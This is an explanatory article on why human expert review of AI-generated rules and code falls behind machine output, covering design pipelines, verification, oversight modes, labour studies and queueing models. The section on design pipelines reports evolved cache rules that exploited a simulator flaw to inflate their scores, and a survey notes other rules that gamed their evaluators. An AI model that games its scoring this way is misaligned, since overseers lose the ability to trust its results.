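# Human validation of machine-generated solutions: limits of scale and costs in real-time systems

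## What does it mean for a person to validate a machine's solution?

Human validation of machine-generated solutions means that a qualified person examines what a machine has produced, such as a program, a network configuration or a mathematical proof, and decides whether it may be used. Engineers have long approved one another's work this way. The practice became harder to keep up once large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to write large amounts of working code, because a machine can now propose solutions faster than anyone qualified can read them.

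A design pipeline is an automated process that generates candidate solutions, usually tests them, and passes them on for use. A validation gate is a point in that pipeline that no output may pass until a person approves it. That person is an expert reviewer, who knows both the field and the particular system well enough to judge the output. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), a study of security specialists judging LLM-written rules for spotting network intrusions, skilled participants worked through large amounts of context and found the problems, while less skilled ones lost accuracy on the same material. Participants judged only 37.5% of the rules favourably, so reviewers at such a gate could reject most of the outputs they receive.

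### A design pipeline, step by step

Communication networks run on heuristics, quick rules that usually give a good answer but carry no guarantee of the best one. The scheduler in a mobile base station is a typical case. It divides the available radio spectrum among the phones in range, and in a 5G network it does so afresh in every time slot, which lasted half a millisecond in the test network that Elkael, Polese and colleagues (2025) used for *ALLSTaR*. A well-known rule, proportional fair scheduling, ranks the phones by a simple fraction:

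*priority = data rate the phone could get right now ÷ average rate it has had recently*

The phones with the highest value go first. Good reception raises the numerator and a recent lack of service lowers the denominator, so either can be enough to give a phone its turn. Using a different formula changes how service is shared among all the users in the cell.

Operators need new rules because a fixed rule cannot adjust when traffic or goals change, and according to *NetRL* (2026), each adaptation takes further work by experts. No single rule suits every workload, either. For *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested 17 established rules for managing a computer's cache (a small, fast store of data) on 106 recorded workloads, and no rule performed best on even half of them. In automated heuristic design, a language model writes such rules. Namvar, Gallego and colleagues (2026)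 describe how to do this for networks in *Automated Heuristic Design for Network Operations*.

People first write a problem statement that describes in ordinary language which decisions the rule must make, which limits it must respect and what it should achieve. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* that people then turn this description into a formal model, with variables for the decisions, constraints for the limits and an objective function that measures success. Namvar and colleagues advise keeping most of the network function as a fixed skeleton and letting one short piece change, such as a priority formula like the one above.

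Next, a program draws a few earlier rules from a database, favoring good ones, adds instructions and sends them to the language model, which returns a modified rule. An evaluator then runs the new rule in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and gives its performance a single score. Simulators allow this testing without risk to a live system, which is one reason *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) describes computer systems as especially well suited to AI-driven design.

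Namvar and colleagues tried the method on error correction in 5G, the step at which a receiver reconstructs damaged data. They multiplied the penalty for catastrophic failure by a billion, for blocks of data that the receiver could not decode by ten million, for the bit error rate by a million, and for the number of computing rounds by one, so a rule cannot make up for lost data by being fast. The evaluator discards rules that crash or time out, the rest go back into the database, and the loop repeats. The best rule appeared after about 130,000 programs and performed as well as the state-of-the-art human-designed rule.

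Human approval comes after the scoring, so the engineer sees only the one or few rules that scored highest, not all 130,000 programs. This review is useful because a high score can come from a flaw in the scoring. When Dwivedula and colleagues let a language model evolve cache rules freely for fifty rounds, several of the results, including the top scorer, declared 16 bytes of bookkeeping data per stored object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which inflated the rules' scores. After the researchers fixed the fault by hand, the best rule still beat a plain first-in-first-out policy by between 1.2% and 13.66%. They nevertheless consider manual review impractical once machines write such rules at scale.

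Deployment means using the approved rule in the live system. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to evolve programs, produced a new priority rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines. Google scored the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, then deployed it across the whole fleet. Such deployments are still uncommon in the published work. Among the comparable systems in the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), only AlphaEvolve has a reported use in production, and several of the studies encountered rules that exploited flaws in their evaluator or searches that stalled.

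### Verification and validation

A reviewer has to establish two things about a machine-made rule. Verification shows that the rule meets its specification, and validation shows that the specification describes what the operator needs. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), which goes back to a text drafted for NASA in the 1990s, phrases these as the questions "Are we building the system right?" and "Are we building the right system?" NASA's engineering guidance ties verification to the written requirements, and validation to the product's purpose in the environment where people will use it.

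Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *claimcheck*. Someone wants a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, not that it contain the same items as the input. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. A verifier, software that proves code correct against a written specification, will pass it.

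The scheduler tests by Elkael and colleagues include a less artificial case. They had a language model read research papers and write the scheduling rules described there. One paper proposed a rule to favour "cell-edge" users, the people with poor reception far from the mast. The model's code for this rule passed verification. It worked in all five attempts, a second model graded its fidelity to the paper at 8.8 out of 10 on average, and the researchers found no discrepancy when they reviewed it manually.

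Then the team ran the rule on a live 5G test network with five modems, two of them in spots with poor reception, and compared it with proportional fair scheduling. The three well-placed modems gained about 15 megabits per second in total. Of the two badly placed ones, one rose from 14.00 to 15.67 megabits per second and the other fell from 13.25 to 11.07, so their combined throughput fell slightly even though the rule was meant to help them. Elkael and colleagues suspect this happened because the rule identifies edge users by low average throughput rather than weak signal, so a well-placed phone can qualify for help after a slow period. Finding the problem took a trial under real conditions by people who knew the rule's purpose. Comparing the code with the paper more closely would not have exposed it, because the two matched.

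The literature does not use the terms "validation" and "verification" consistently. Da Ros and colleagues use "validation" both for checking a model against the real situation and for checking code against the model. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to checks that solvers and other language models carry out with no person involved. In practice, the engineer at a validation gate often does both validation and verification. Exact checkers, programs that decide by fixed rules whether an output meets a formal requirement, can do some of the verification, but they need a written requirement, and what the operator wants may not be written down.

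### Before, during or after

A human in the loop acts as a gate, so nothing happens until that person approves. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, gives an example of each. In the first, an AI system flags a possible tumour on an X-ray and a doctor confirms the diagnosis. In the second, a bank's system blocks suspicious transactions and an analyst can reverse the block.

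In an after-the-fact audit, people examine decisions that have already taken effect, singly or in aggregate. Reviewing aggregate results scales well, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect.

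How much a person in the loop can contribute depends on what the system lets them do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) models the person as an "oracle", which in the theory of computation is a device that a program can consult while it runs. In the paper's example, a route planner can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the trip with the driver from the start. In the accept-or-reject version, the planner computes the same route whoever is driving, and the paper classes the driver's role as mere monitoring, a form of being "on the loop".

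Under the more usual definition, a person who can only approve or reject a machine's solution is still in the loop, because nothing proceeds without their approval. Even so, an engineer limited to those two options can keep bad rules out but can't improve a rule. Approval also has to involve some judgement. Someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without thinking is in the loop, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that they provide no meaningful oversight.

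### Approving a rule and approving what the rule does

A scheduler that allocates spectrum every half millisecond makes 2,000 decisions a second, or about 173 million a day. In the network of Elkael and colleagues, the software had roughly 0.4 milliseconds to make each decision before performance began to suffer. No person can approve decisions at that rate, but a person can approve the rule that produces them, and that single approval covers every decision made under the rule. If an engineer spends half an hour reviewing a new rule, the scheduler makes 3.6 million allocations under the existing one in that time.

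People do approve single actions where machines act more slowly. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, by default asks its user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention. Many users stop approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports company usage data in which new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, at around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so in effect they have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the work and intervening when needed (on the loop).

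Standing rules fall between the two kinds of approval. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group decided on each of 18 actions that an AI agent proposed, while another group first set rules about which kinds of action needed their consent. The second group received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18. Including the time spent setting rules, they took 128.8 seconds, compared with 142.1 for the first group, but the difference was not reliable. The saving should grow with the number of actions, because people set the rules only once.

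Approving a design makes that saving much larger, but engineers have to judge the rule before knowing every case it will handle, and any fault they miss recurs in every decision it affects. If traffic changes, a previously sound approval may no longer hold. An operator who approves designs therefore still has reason to have someone monitor the live network or audit it afterwards.

### One engineer, thirty minutes a rule

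In a hypothetical example, a network operator's pipeline proposes new scheduling rules, perhaps a separate one for each type of site and traffic pattern. Every rule must pass a validation gate staffed by one engineer, who needs 30 minutes to check each rule. Three quantities describe how such a gate performs: throughput, latency and the number of faults that get through.

Throughput is the number of outputs a stage completes per unit of time. The engineer can check two rules an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day without breaks. New rules cannot enter service faster than that, however many the pipeline generates.

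Latency is the time from when someone needs an output, or the pipeline has it ready, to when it takes effect. Here it is at least 30 minutes, and longer if the engineer is busy with another rule or has gone home. If a rule is ready at 5 p.m. on Friday and the engineer starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday, the rule takes effect at least 64.5 hours after it was ready.

If the pipeline sends *N* rules to the gate, a share *p* of them are faulty, and the engineer stops a share *d* of the faulty ones (the detection rate), then *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) faulty rules reach the network. With 100 rules, 10 of them faulty, and a detection rate of 70%, three get through, and each can misallocate spectrum up to 2,000 times a second. Cutting the check to 15 minutes would double throughput and shorten the wait, but if the detection rate then dropped to 50%, five faulty rules would get through instead of three.

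## Why does expert review fall behind as machine output grows?

Expert review falls behind when machine output grows faster than the available hours of people who can judge it. This happens even if machines are no better than people at design. One engineer who checks 16 rules a day can keep up with a pipeline that proposes 16 a day. If the pipeline proposes 160, the operator has to employ ten engineers, let 144 rules a day pile up, or put some of them into service unchecked.

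### Four premises

There are four reasons to expect that it will.

Generating solutions gets cheaper as computing gets cheaper. An operator who wants to try ten times as many programs as the roughly 130,000 that Namvar and colleagues tried needs more processors but no additional engineers. Better language models lower the cost further if they find a good rule in fewer attempts.

An expert has to spend time checking each output. Good tools can shorten the work, but faster processors don't make experts read faster, so checking twice as many outputs takes roughly twice as many hours.

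Experts take a long time to train, so an operator that needs twice as many reviewers by next quarter can only hire them from other employers. This doesn't increase the total number of reviewers in the industry.

A reviewer's knowledge is also specific to a particular system, so an equally skilled engineer from another company would need time with the code before their approval meant much. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied several hundred companies that write software. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews, according to Woodruff's summary of the study, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). In an interview quoted in Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), one junior engineer told the researchers that only one senior colleague was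 allowed to approve changes on their project and got to the junior's work about once a week.

Review work grows with machine output because generating outputs takes little effort and each check takes a fixed amount of expert time. The number of experts can't grow as fast because training is slow and the work requires local knowledge. This conclusion holds only for an operator that checks every output. Checking a tenth of them takes a tenth of the work but leaves any faults in the rest undetected. The fixed time per check is the most disputable assumption, because a much faster method of checking would end the shortage without adding experts.

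### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model on similar premises. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is what it takes to have a machine do the task, and it falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is what it takes a person to establish that the machine did the task properly. It can fall only so far, because verification requires human time and experience, and because results take time to appear. For example, a flaw in a rule for handling rare traffic surges may not show until the next surge.

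Between what machines can do cheaply and what people can afford to verify lies what Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap. The two costs divide all work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

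The first popular AI products produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds, so they belong in the safe industrial zone. As the cost to automate falls, tasks move from the lower row to the upper one. A task then lands in the runaway risk zone if a machine can do it for almost nothing but checking the result is still too expensive.

Firms may use unverified output because doing so can be what Catalini and colleagues call "privately rational". As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of outputs are faulty, a review costs $60, and the reviewer stops 70% of the faulty ones. Each fault that gets through costs the firm $1,000 and other people $3,000. A review then saves the firm an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × $1,000 = $35, which is less than it costs, so the firm skips it. Counting everyone's losses, the average saving would be $140, more than the review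 costs. The firm would decide differently if it had to pay for all the harm, and liability is among the remedies that Catalini and colleagues propose.

They also expect human review to deteriorate over time, for two reasons. People learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs trains fewer future reviewers. They call this the "missing junior loop". Senior staff also write down what they know and correct the machines' mistakes, which produces training data for systems that may replace them (the "codifier's curse"). If a second AI does the checking but has the same blind spots as the first, it will miss the same faults, and its approval will give people unwarranted confidence.

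The evidence for this decline is still thin. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* cites research that found employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs had fallen by around 16%. Chen and Stratton's study, in its August 2026 version, found no significant effect on employment at firms that adopted coding agents. Its estimate rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. Neither figure separates junior staff from senior. Any shortage of reviewers caused by having fewer junior staff would take years to appear.

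The widening gap follows almost directly from the assumptions that one cost falls exponentially and the other has a floor. Catalini and colleagues add an account of who loses as the gap widens. They don't regard the floor as permanent, and they recommend investing in tools that record what AI systems did and in simulated practice that trains experts faster.

### How much finished work does extra machine output produce?

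When reviewers are in short supply, extra machine output still has value, but each addition is worth less than the one before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) quantify this effect for software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*.

One way to model software production is as a chain of stages. Developers write lines of code, group related changes into a "commit", and submit finished changes as a "pull request", which asks colleagues to review them and merge them into the project. Developers periodically publish a release, a numbered version for people to use. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. AI can make the people at a stage faster, as autocomplete does for someone typing code, or it can take over the stage and leave people to review the result.

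The extent to which human effort limits overall output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If it is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and if it is very high, either can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of an AI-assisted stage and the human effort that follows it, so neither can make up for much of a shortage in the other.

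In a simple version with one stage, let *X* be machine output, *H* human effort and *Y* finished output:

*Y = (0.5 X⁻³ + 0.5 H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The exponent of −3 comes from the estimated elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The equal weights of 0.5 are assumed for illustration, not estimated in the study. At the start, *X* and *H* are both 1, so *Y* is also 1. If machine output doubles and human effort stays the same, the first term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.0625. The sum is then 0.5625, which makes *Y* 1.21, a 21% increase in finished output.

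Further increases do very little, because the first term is already close to zero and the human term doesn't change:

| Machine output *X* (human effort fixed at 1) | Finished output *Y*, elasticity 0.25 | Finished output *Y*, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

Even unlimited machine output raises the total by only 26%. This limit results from the low elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, where the inputs replace each other more easily, output keeps rising (right-hand column). The limit also depends on the assumed weights. If human effort had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the limit would be 115%.

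Extra human effort, however, becomes very valuable. Once machine output has doubled, doubling human effort as well raises *Y* from 1.21 to 2. When machine output is unlimited, a 10% increase in human effort raises finished output by 10%.

The gain shrinks further with each additional stage. If the 21% gain from the first stage enters a second stage with the same formula and the same fixed human effort, it falls to 9%, and to 4% after a third such stage.

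A blog post on *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) compares this result to a similar one in computing, Amdahl's law. If half of a job's running time can't be shortened, speeding up the other half can at most double the overall speed. Likewise, a developer who spends half the week writing code and half reviewing it could finish twice as much if writing took no time. This gain is larger than 26% because the developer spends the freed hours reviewing, whereas the formula above keeps human effort fixed. The gain therefore depends largely on whether people who no longer need to write code can become reviewers.

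### From lines of code to releases

The estimate of 0.25 comes from data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, between 2022 and 2026. Demirer and colleagues combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison with developers working at the same time would have been unreliable, because some who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The researchers also ran a placebo test on coding tools without AI and found no sign that adopters had been following a different trend before adoption.

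After developers began using interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside them, they produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more releases. With autocomplete tools, they produced 228% more lines of code and 36% more commits, but only 10% more releases. Across all generations of tools, including autonomous agents that work through a task alone, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves, so the 30% reflects the earlier tools.

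These figures are from the May 2026 version of the paper. Pipeline Mag gives different figures for the same paper in October (more than 500,000 developers, with effects of 240%, 80% and 30%), and they decline in much the same way.

The 741% is the least informative of these numbers, because machines tend to write at length and extra lines have no value in themselves. The drop from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases is more relevant here, because review happens between the two. But the number of releases can understate the gain, since a release can contain any number of changes. A project on a monthly schedule will publish twelve versions a year however much work goes into each.

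The elasticity is also not separate evidence that reviewers cause the drop. Demirer and colleagues chose the value that best reproduces the fall in gains along the chain, so anything else that keeps code from becoming a release, such as a lack of users, also lowers the estimate. Determining whether reviewers are the cause requires examining the reviews themselves.

### What happened at firms that adopted coding agents

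Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, which makes software that companies use to track their engineering teams. The data show when an engineer submitted a change, how long the review took and whether the planned work was finished. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted AI coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison works if the date of adoption has little to do with how a firm was already changing. They argue that this condition holds because buying such a tool involves security checks, legal approval and trials, and the time these take varies a great deal between firms.

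The version of 14 November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff reports these changes after firms adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Planned tasks finished | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
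| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The finished tasks are "issues" in Jira, a program where teams list planned work and mark it as resolved once it is in use. Firms finished more of these tasks, but the number of pull requests grew more than twice as fast. Dividing one increase by the other suggests that each finished task now takes about 19% more pull requests. Because this could be explained by AI-assisted changes belonging to bigger tasks, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer in the August version, and found no change in the average predicted time.

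Managers moved people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour going into coding fell by 22.7% and the labour going into review rose by 43.4%, but approval times still grew by more than half. An engineer who has stopped writing code for one part of a product doesn't necessarily know the other parts well enough to review them. The high share of reviews by people who already knew the code suggests that firms avoid assigning reviews to engineers who don't.

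Two days before reporting these results, Woodruff had written that overloaded teams mostly rubber-stamp changes and that their software breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the paper, because reviewers at these firms took longer and commented more while bug reports stayed level. He cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug counts are a poor measure of serious outages, on which the paper has no data. Reviewers may also tire under such a load in ways that bug counts would be slow to reflect.

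Chen and Stratton also simulate software output to 2031. Output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review stays as slow as it is now, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The levelling off is the same ceiling as in the calculation above, this time in a larger model fitted to real firms. The exact numbers deserve little trust because the forecast covers five years of fast-changing technology, but the difference between them shows how much a firm could gain from quicker approvals. A firm could speed up approvals by making changes easier to understand or by having people approve them without much reading, and Woodruff points out that a chart of approval times looks the same in both cases.

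### Other explanations for the slowdown

Longer reviews alongside more code fit the argument that experts have become scarce, but they fit other accounts too.

Drafts may have become worse as well as more numerous. In the August version of the study, reviewers asked for changes to about 13% of pull requests before firms adopted agents, and the share rose by 12 percentage points afterwards. The size of the average pull request didn't change significantly. Pipeline Mag concludes that reviewers are repairing poor drafts and that hiring more reviewers would treat the wrong problem, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. In the November version, review labour grew by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%. If the two estimates can be compared directly, labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, and most of the additional work came from the increase in pull requests. Other data, however,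 show pull requests getting larger. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in an analysis by DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, and that some large groups at Meta have thousands of reviews pending.

Poor drafts and a shortage of experts can both cause review to fall behind. A draft that needs two rounds of comments takes more of an expert's time than one that needs a single round. Poor drafts call for a different remedy, however, since a pipeline that tested its drafts more thoroughly before submitting them would reduce reviewers' workload without requiring them to read faster.

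Firms may also have tightened their rules on approval. The junior engineer with the once-a-week reviewer said that their company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. The wait grew partly because management let fewer people approve code. This is one account from Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, so it can't show how common such rules are. The rule is also a response to the shortage of expert reviewers, since managers who restrict approval to senior engineers evidently believe that only a few people can judge the code.

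Weak demand would explain much of the GitHub result. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps but no increase in their total use during the first three months. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The researchers can't tell whether these apps are poor or whether users need time to discover them. Either way, developers who expect no users have little reason to publish another version, however quickly colleagues approve the code. Weak demand may well limit releases by individual developers on GitHub, but it is a poor explanation for why reviews took longer at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, because it should leave reviewers with the same amount of work or less.

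Some of the obstacles after coding don't involve experts reading code. An O'Reilly article lists product decisions, compliance and infrastructure among the things that delayed software long before AI wrote any of it. It also reports a June 2026 talk in which Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, said that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks. She also mentioned the automated systems that build and test each change, which need more computers rather than more reviewers.

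Engineers disagree about where the worst delay is. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% of respondents to a survey by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers, named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and had an interest in a high figure.

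The firms in Chen and Stratton's data probably had a real shortage of reviewers, since their reviews took longer. The evidence for a shortage is weaker for the GitHub developers, because nobody measured how long their reviews took and several causes could produce the same drop from code to releases.

### Is checking easier than creating?

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Sudoku puzzles and many timetabling problems are also easier to check than to solve. They belong to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Expert review would hardly be a bottleneck if all machine-made designs were this easy to check.

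For a validation gate, though, the relevant comparison is between human checking time and machine creation time. Suppose an engineer needs five hours to write a scheduling rule and 30 minutes to check one. Checking is then ten times faster than writing, so one reviewer can keep up with ten colleagues who write rules by hand. A machine that writes 100 rules in those five hours gives the reviewer 50 hours of work. The reviewer's tenfold advantage over a human author stays fixed as machine output grows. If that output doubled every year from the level of one human author, a single reviewer would fall behind in the fourth year.

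The factoring example is also convenient because one multiplication settles the whole question. Few designs have such a test. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so no one could run enough tests to prove that it never fails, although a single wrong answer proves that it is faulty. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but only if someone has written down what the function should do. But the "cell-edge" rule that Elkael and colleagues tested matched its written description, and its weakness appeared only when the team ran it on a live network.

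Writing code teaches the writer how it works, so a reviewer can ask a colleague why a strange line is there and usually get an answer. The person who submits machine-written code may not know. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026), which includes a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company, found that reviewers' burden grows when developers take too little responsibility for the AI-assisted code they submit. In the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

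Checking an output is easier than creating it when a quick test can show whether it is correct. But a machine can usually run such a test by itself, and the outputs it tests no longer need an expert. Experts are left with the outputs that have no quick test, so as automated testing improves, the average item they review gets harder to check, even while the total workload falls.

### Will better models need less checking?

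If machines made fewer mistakes, reviewers could safely check less of their work. Demirer and colleagues write that how much the bottleneck eases will depend partly on whether AI tools produce better code that requires less review. In Chen and Stratton's model, better drafts are also the solution if poor quality causes the slowdown.

An operator would first have to know that mistakes had become rare. If *n* checked outputs contain no faults, the operator can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that fewer than one rule in 1,000 is faulty, reviewers would have to check 3,000 rules and find no faults. At 30 minutes each, that would take one engineer 1,500 hours, or about nine months. This assumes that the engineer notices every fault. An engineer who notices 70% of them would have to check nearly 4,300 rules. The result may not hold for a new model or a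 new kind of task.

The 3,000 checks are enough whether the pipeline produces ten thousand rules or ten million, as long as the reviewers pick their sample at random and the faults are of the same kind throughout. An operator who only needs to know the fault rate can therefore stop paying for an hour of expert time on every rule. But at one fault in 1,000, a pipeline that delivers a million rules still delivers about 1,000 faulty ones, and the sample doesn't show which they are.

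People also give better models more work. If the share of faulty outputs halves while the number of outputs triples, the number of faulty outputs rises by half. Catalini and colleagues expect people to give more capable systems longer assignments with more at stake, and these take longer to check than the short pieces of code the boom began with.

A rough comparison of the two versions of Chen and Stratton's study suggests that as agents improved, more of the extra code became finished work, but reviewers still needed longer to approve it. The data in the August version end in March 2026, and those in the November version end five months later, by which time firms had newer agents. Between the two versions, the estimated increase in lines of code grew from 30% to 44%. The effect on finished tasks was too small to distinguish from zero in August, when the researchers could rule out an increase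 of more than 12%, but it reached 13.7% in November. The increase in review time was 49% in the earlier version and 56.1% in the later one. The comparison is weak evidence because the sample of firms changed and the two versions may not measure review time in the same way.

AI might also take over part of the reviewing. By the November version, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI reviewers, which are models that evaluate outputs and can be wrong, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Demirer told Eastwood that AI tools can resolve bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. The tools would then be able to handle much of the paperwork around an approval, but the judgement depends on both kinds of knowledge, which is why firms send most reviews to people who already know the code.

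## How long does an output wait for an expert?

The engineer in the network example needs 30 minutes to check a rule, but a rule that arrives while the engineer is busy has to wait first. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how long. The wait depends mostly on how much spare time the engineer has, and it grows steeply as that time runs out.

### Arrivals, checks and backlog

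The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the average number of outputs that reach the gate per hour. The service rate, μ (mu), is the number one reviewer can check per hour of uninterrupted work, which is 2 for this engineer. With one reviewer, utilisation is λ ÷ μ, so if 1.8 rules arrive per hour, the engineer is busy 90% of the time.

Little's law connects the backlog to the delay:

*average number of outputs at the gate = arrival rate × average time each one spends there*

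The count of waiting outputs includes the one the reviewer is working on. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a student who receives 50 emails a day that need an answer and has 150 unanswered on average, so she takes an average of three days to answer one. Suppose each unanswered email costs her a dollar a day. Her inbox then costs her an average of $150 a day. Since 50 new emails arrive each day, each must cost her an average of $3 in total, which is three days at a dollar a day.

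The law holds for any number of reviewers, any order of work and any mix of long and short checks, as long as the averages stay steady. An operator can therefore calculate the average delay at a gate without timing each output. If 16 rules arrive each day and 40 are usually pending, approval takes two and a half days on average.

### One engineer

Predicting the delay before a backlog exists takes one more step. Call the average number of rules at the gate *L* and the average time to approval *W*. A new rule finds *L* rules ahead of it on average. Each takes 1/μ hours to check, and so does the new rule itself, so *W* = *L*/μ + 1/μ. Little's law gives *L* = λ*W*. Putting that into the first equation and solving for *W* gives

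*W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)*

| Rules arriving per hour | Engineer's utilisation | Average time to approval | Average number of rules at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 hour | 1 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 hours | 3 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 hours | 9 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 hours | 19 |
| 1.98 | 99% | 50 hours | 99 |
| 2 | 100% | No stable value | No stable value |

Raising the arrival rate from 1.8 to 1.9 rules an hour, an increase of less than 6%, doubles the time to approval. At 2 an hour, the queue has no stable length, even though the engineer can check as many rules as arrive.

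Rules wait for hours even though the engineer is idle a tenth of the time, because they arrive irregularly and the engineer can't use an idle hour on Monday to review rules that arrive on Tuesday. Catching up is also slow when there is little spare capacity. If rules arrive at 1.8 an hour and the engineer is ill for one day, 14.4 rules pile up. The spare capacity is only 0.2 rules an hour, so clearing them takes about 72 working hours, or nine days. If rules arrived at 1 an hour, the engineer would catch up in a day.

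The formula assumes that rules arrive independently at random moments (a Poisson process) and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with about 63% of checks taking less than the 30-minute average and about 14% taking more than an hour. It also assumes that the engineer checks rules in the order they arrive, at a constant average speed, and that nobody withdraws a rule that has waited too long. All hours are working hours. Under these assumptions, the time a rule takes to get through varies widely. When 1.8 rules arrive per hour, half get through within about three and a half hours, but one in twenty takes more than 15.

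Above 2 rules an hour, the backlog grows. If 17 rules arrive each day and the engineer can check 16, the backlog will reach about 160 after 160 working days, and a new rule will wait ten days. Limiting the engineer's hours protects the engineer but doesn't shorten the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, caps the time reviewers spend in each period so that they don't have to rush. It acknowledges that the backlog and the delay can still grow without bound unless the institution also limits what enters the queue. It suggests making submission more expensive when the queue is under pressure, like a congestion charge. For the operator of a design pipeline, it is easier to set the pipeline to submit fewer rules.

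### A second engineer

When several reviewers take work from one shared queue, the average time to approval is

*W = 1/μ + C ÷ (cμ − λ)*

where *c* is the number of reviewers and *C* is the probability that all of them are busy when an output arrives. This is the Erlang C model, named after the engineer who studied waiting at the Copenhagen telephone exchange. TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models* has the general expression for *C*. For two reviewers it simplifies to 2ρ² ÷ (1 + ρ), where ρ (rho) is utilisation, now λ ÷ (*c*μ).

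Suppose the operator hires a second engineer while rules still arrive at 1.8 per hour. Utilisation falls to 45%, and the chance that both engineers are busy when a rule arrives is about 28%. The average time to approval drops from five hours to about 38 minutes, including 30 minutes for the check itself. If the pipeline then doubles its output to 3.6 rules an hour, utilisation returns to 90% and the average time to approval rises to about 2.6 hours.

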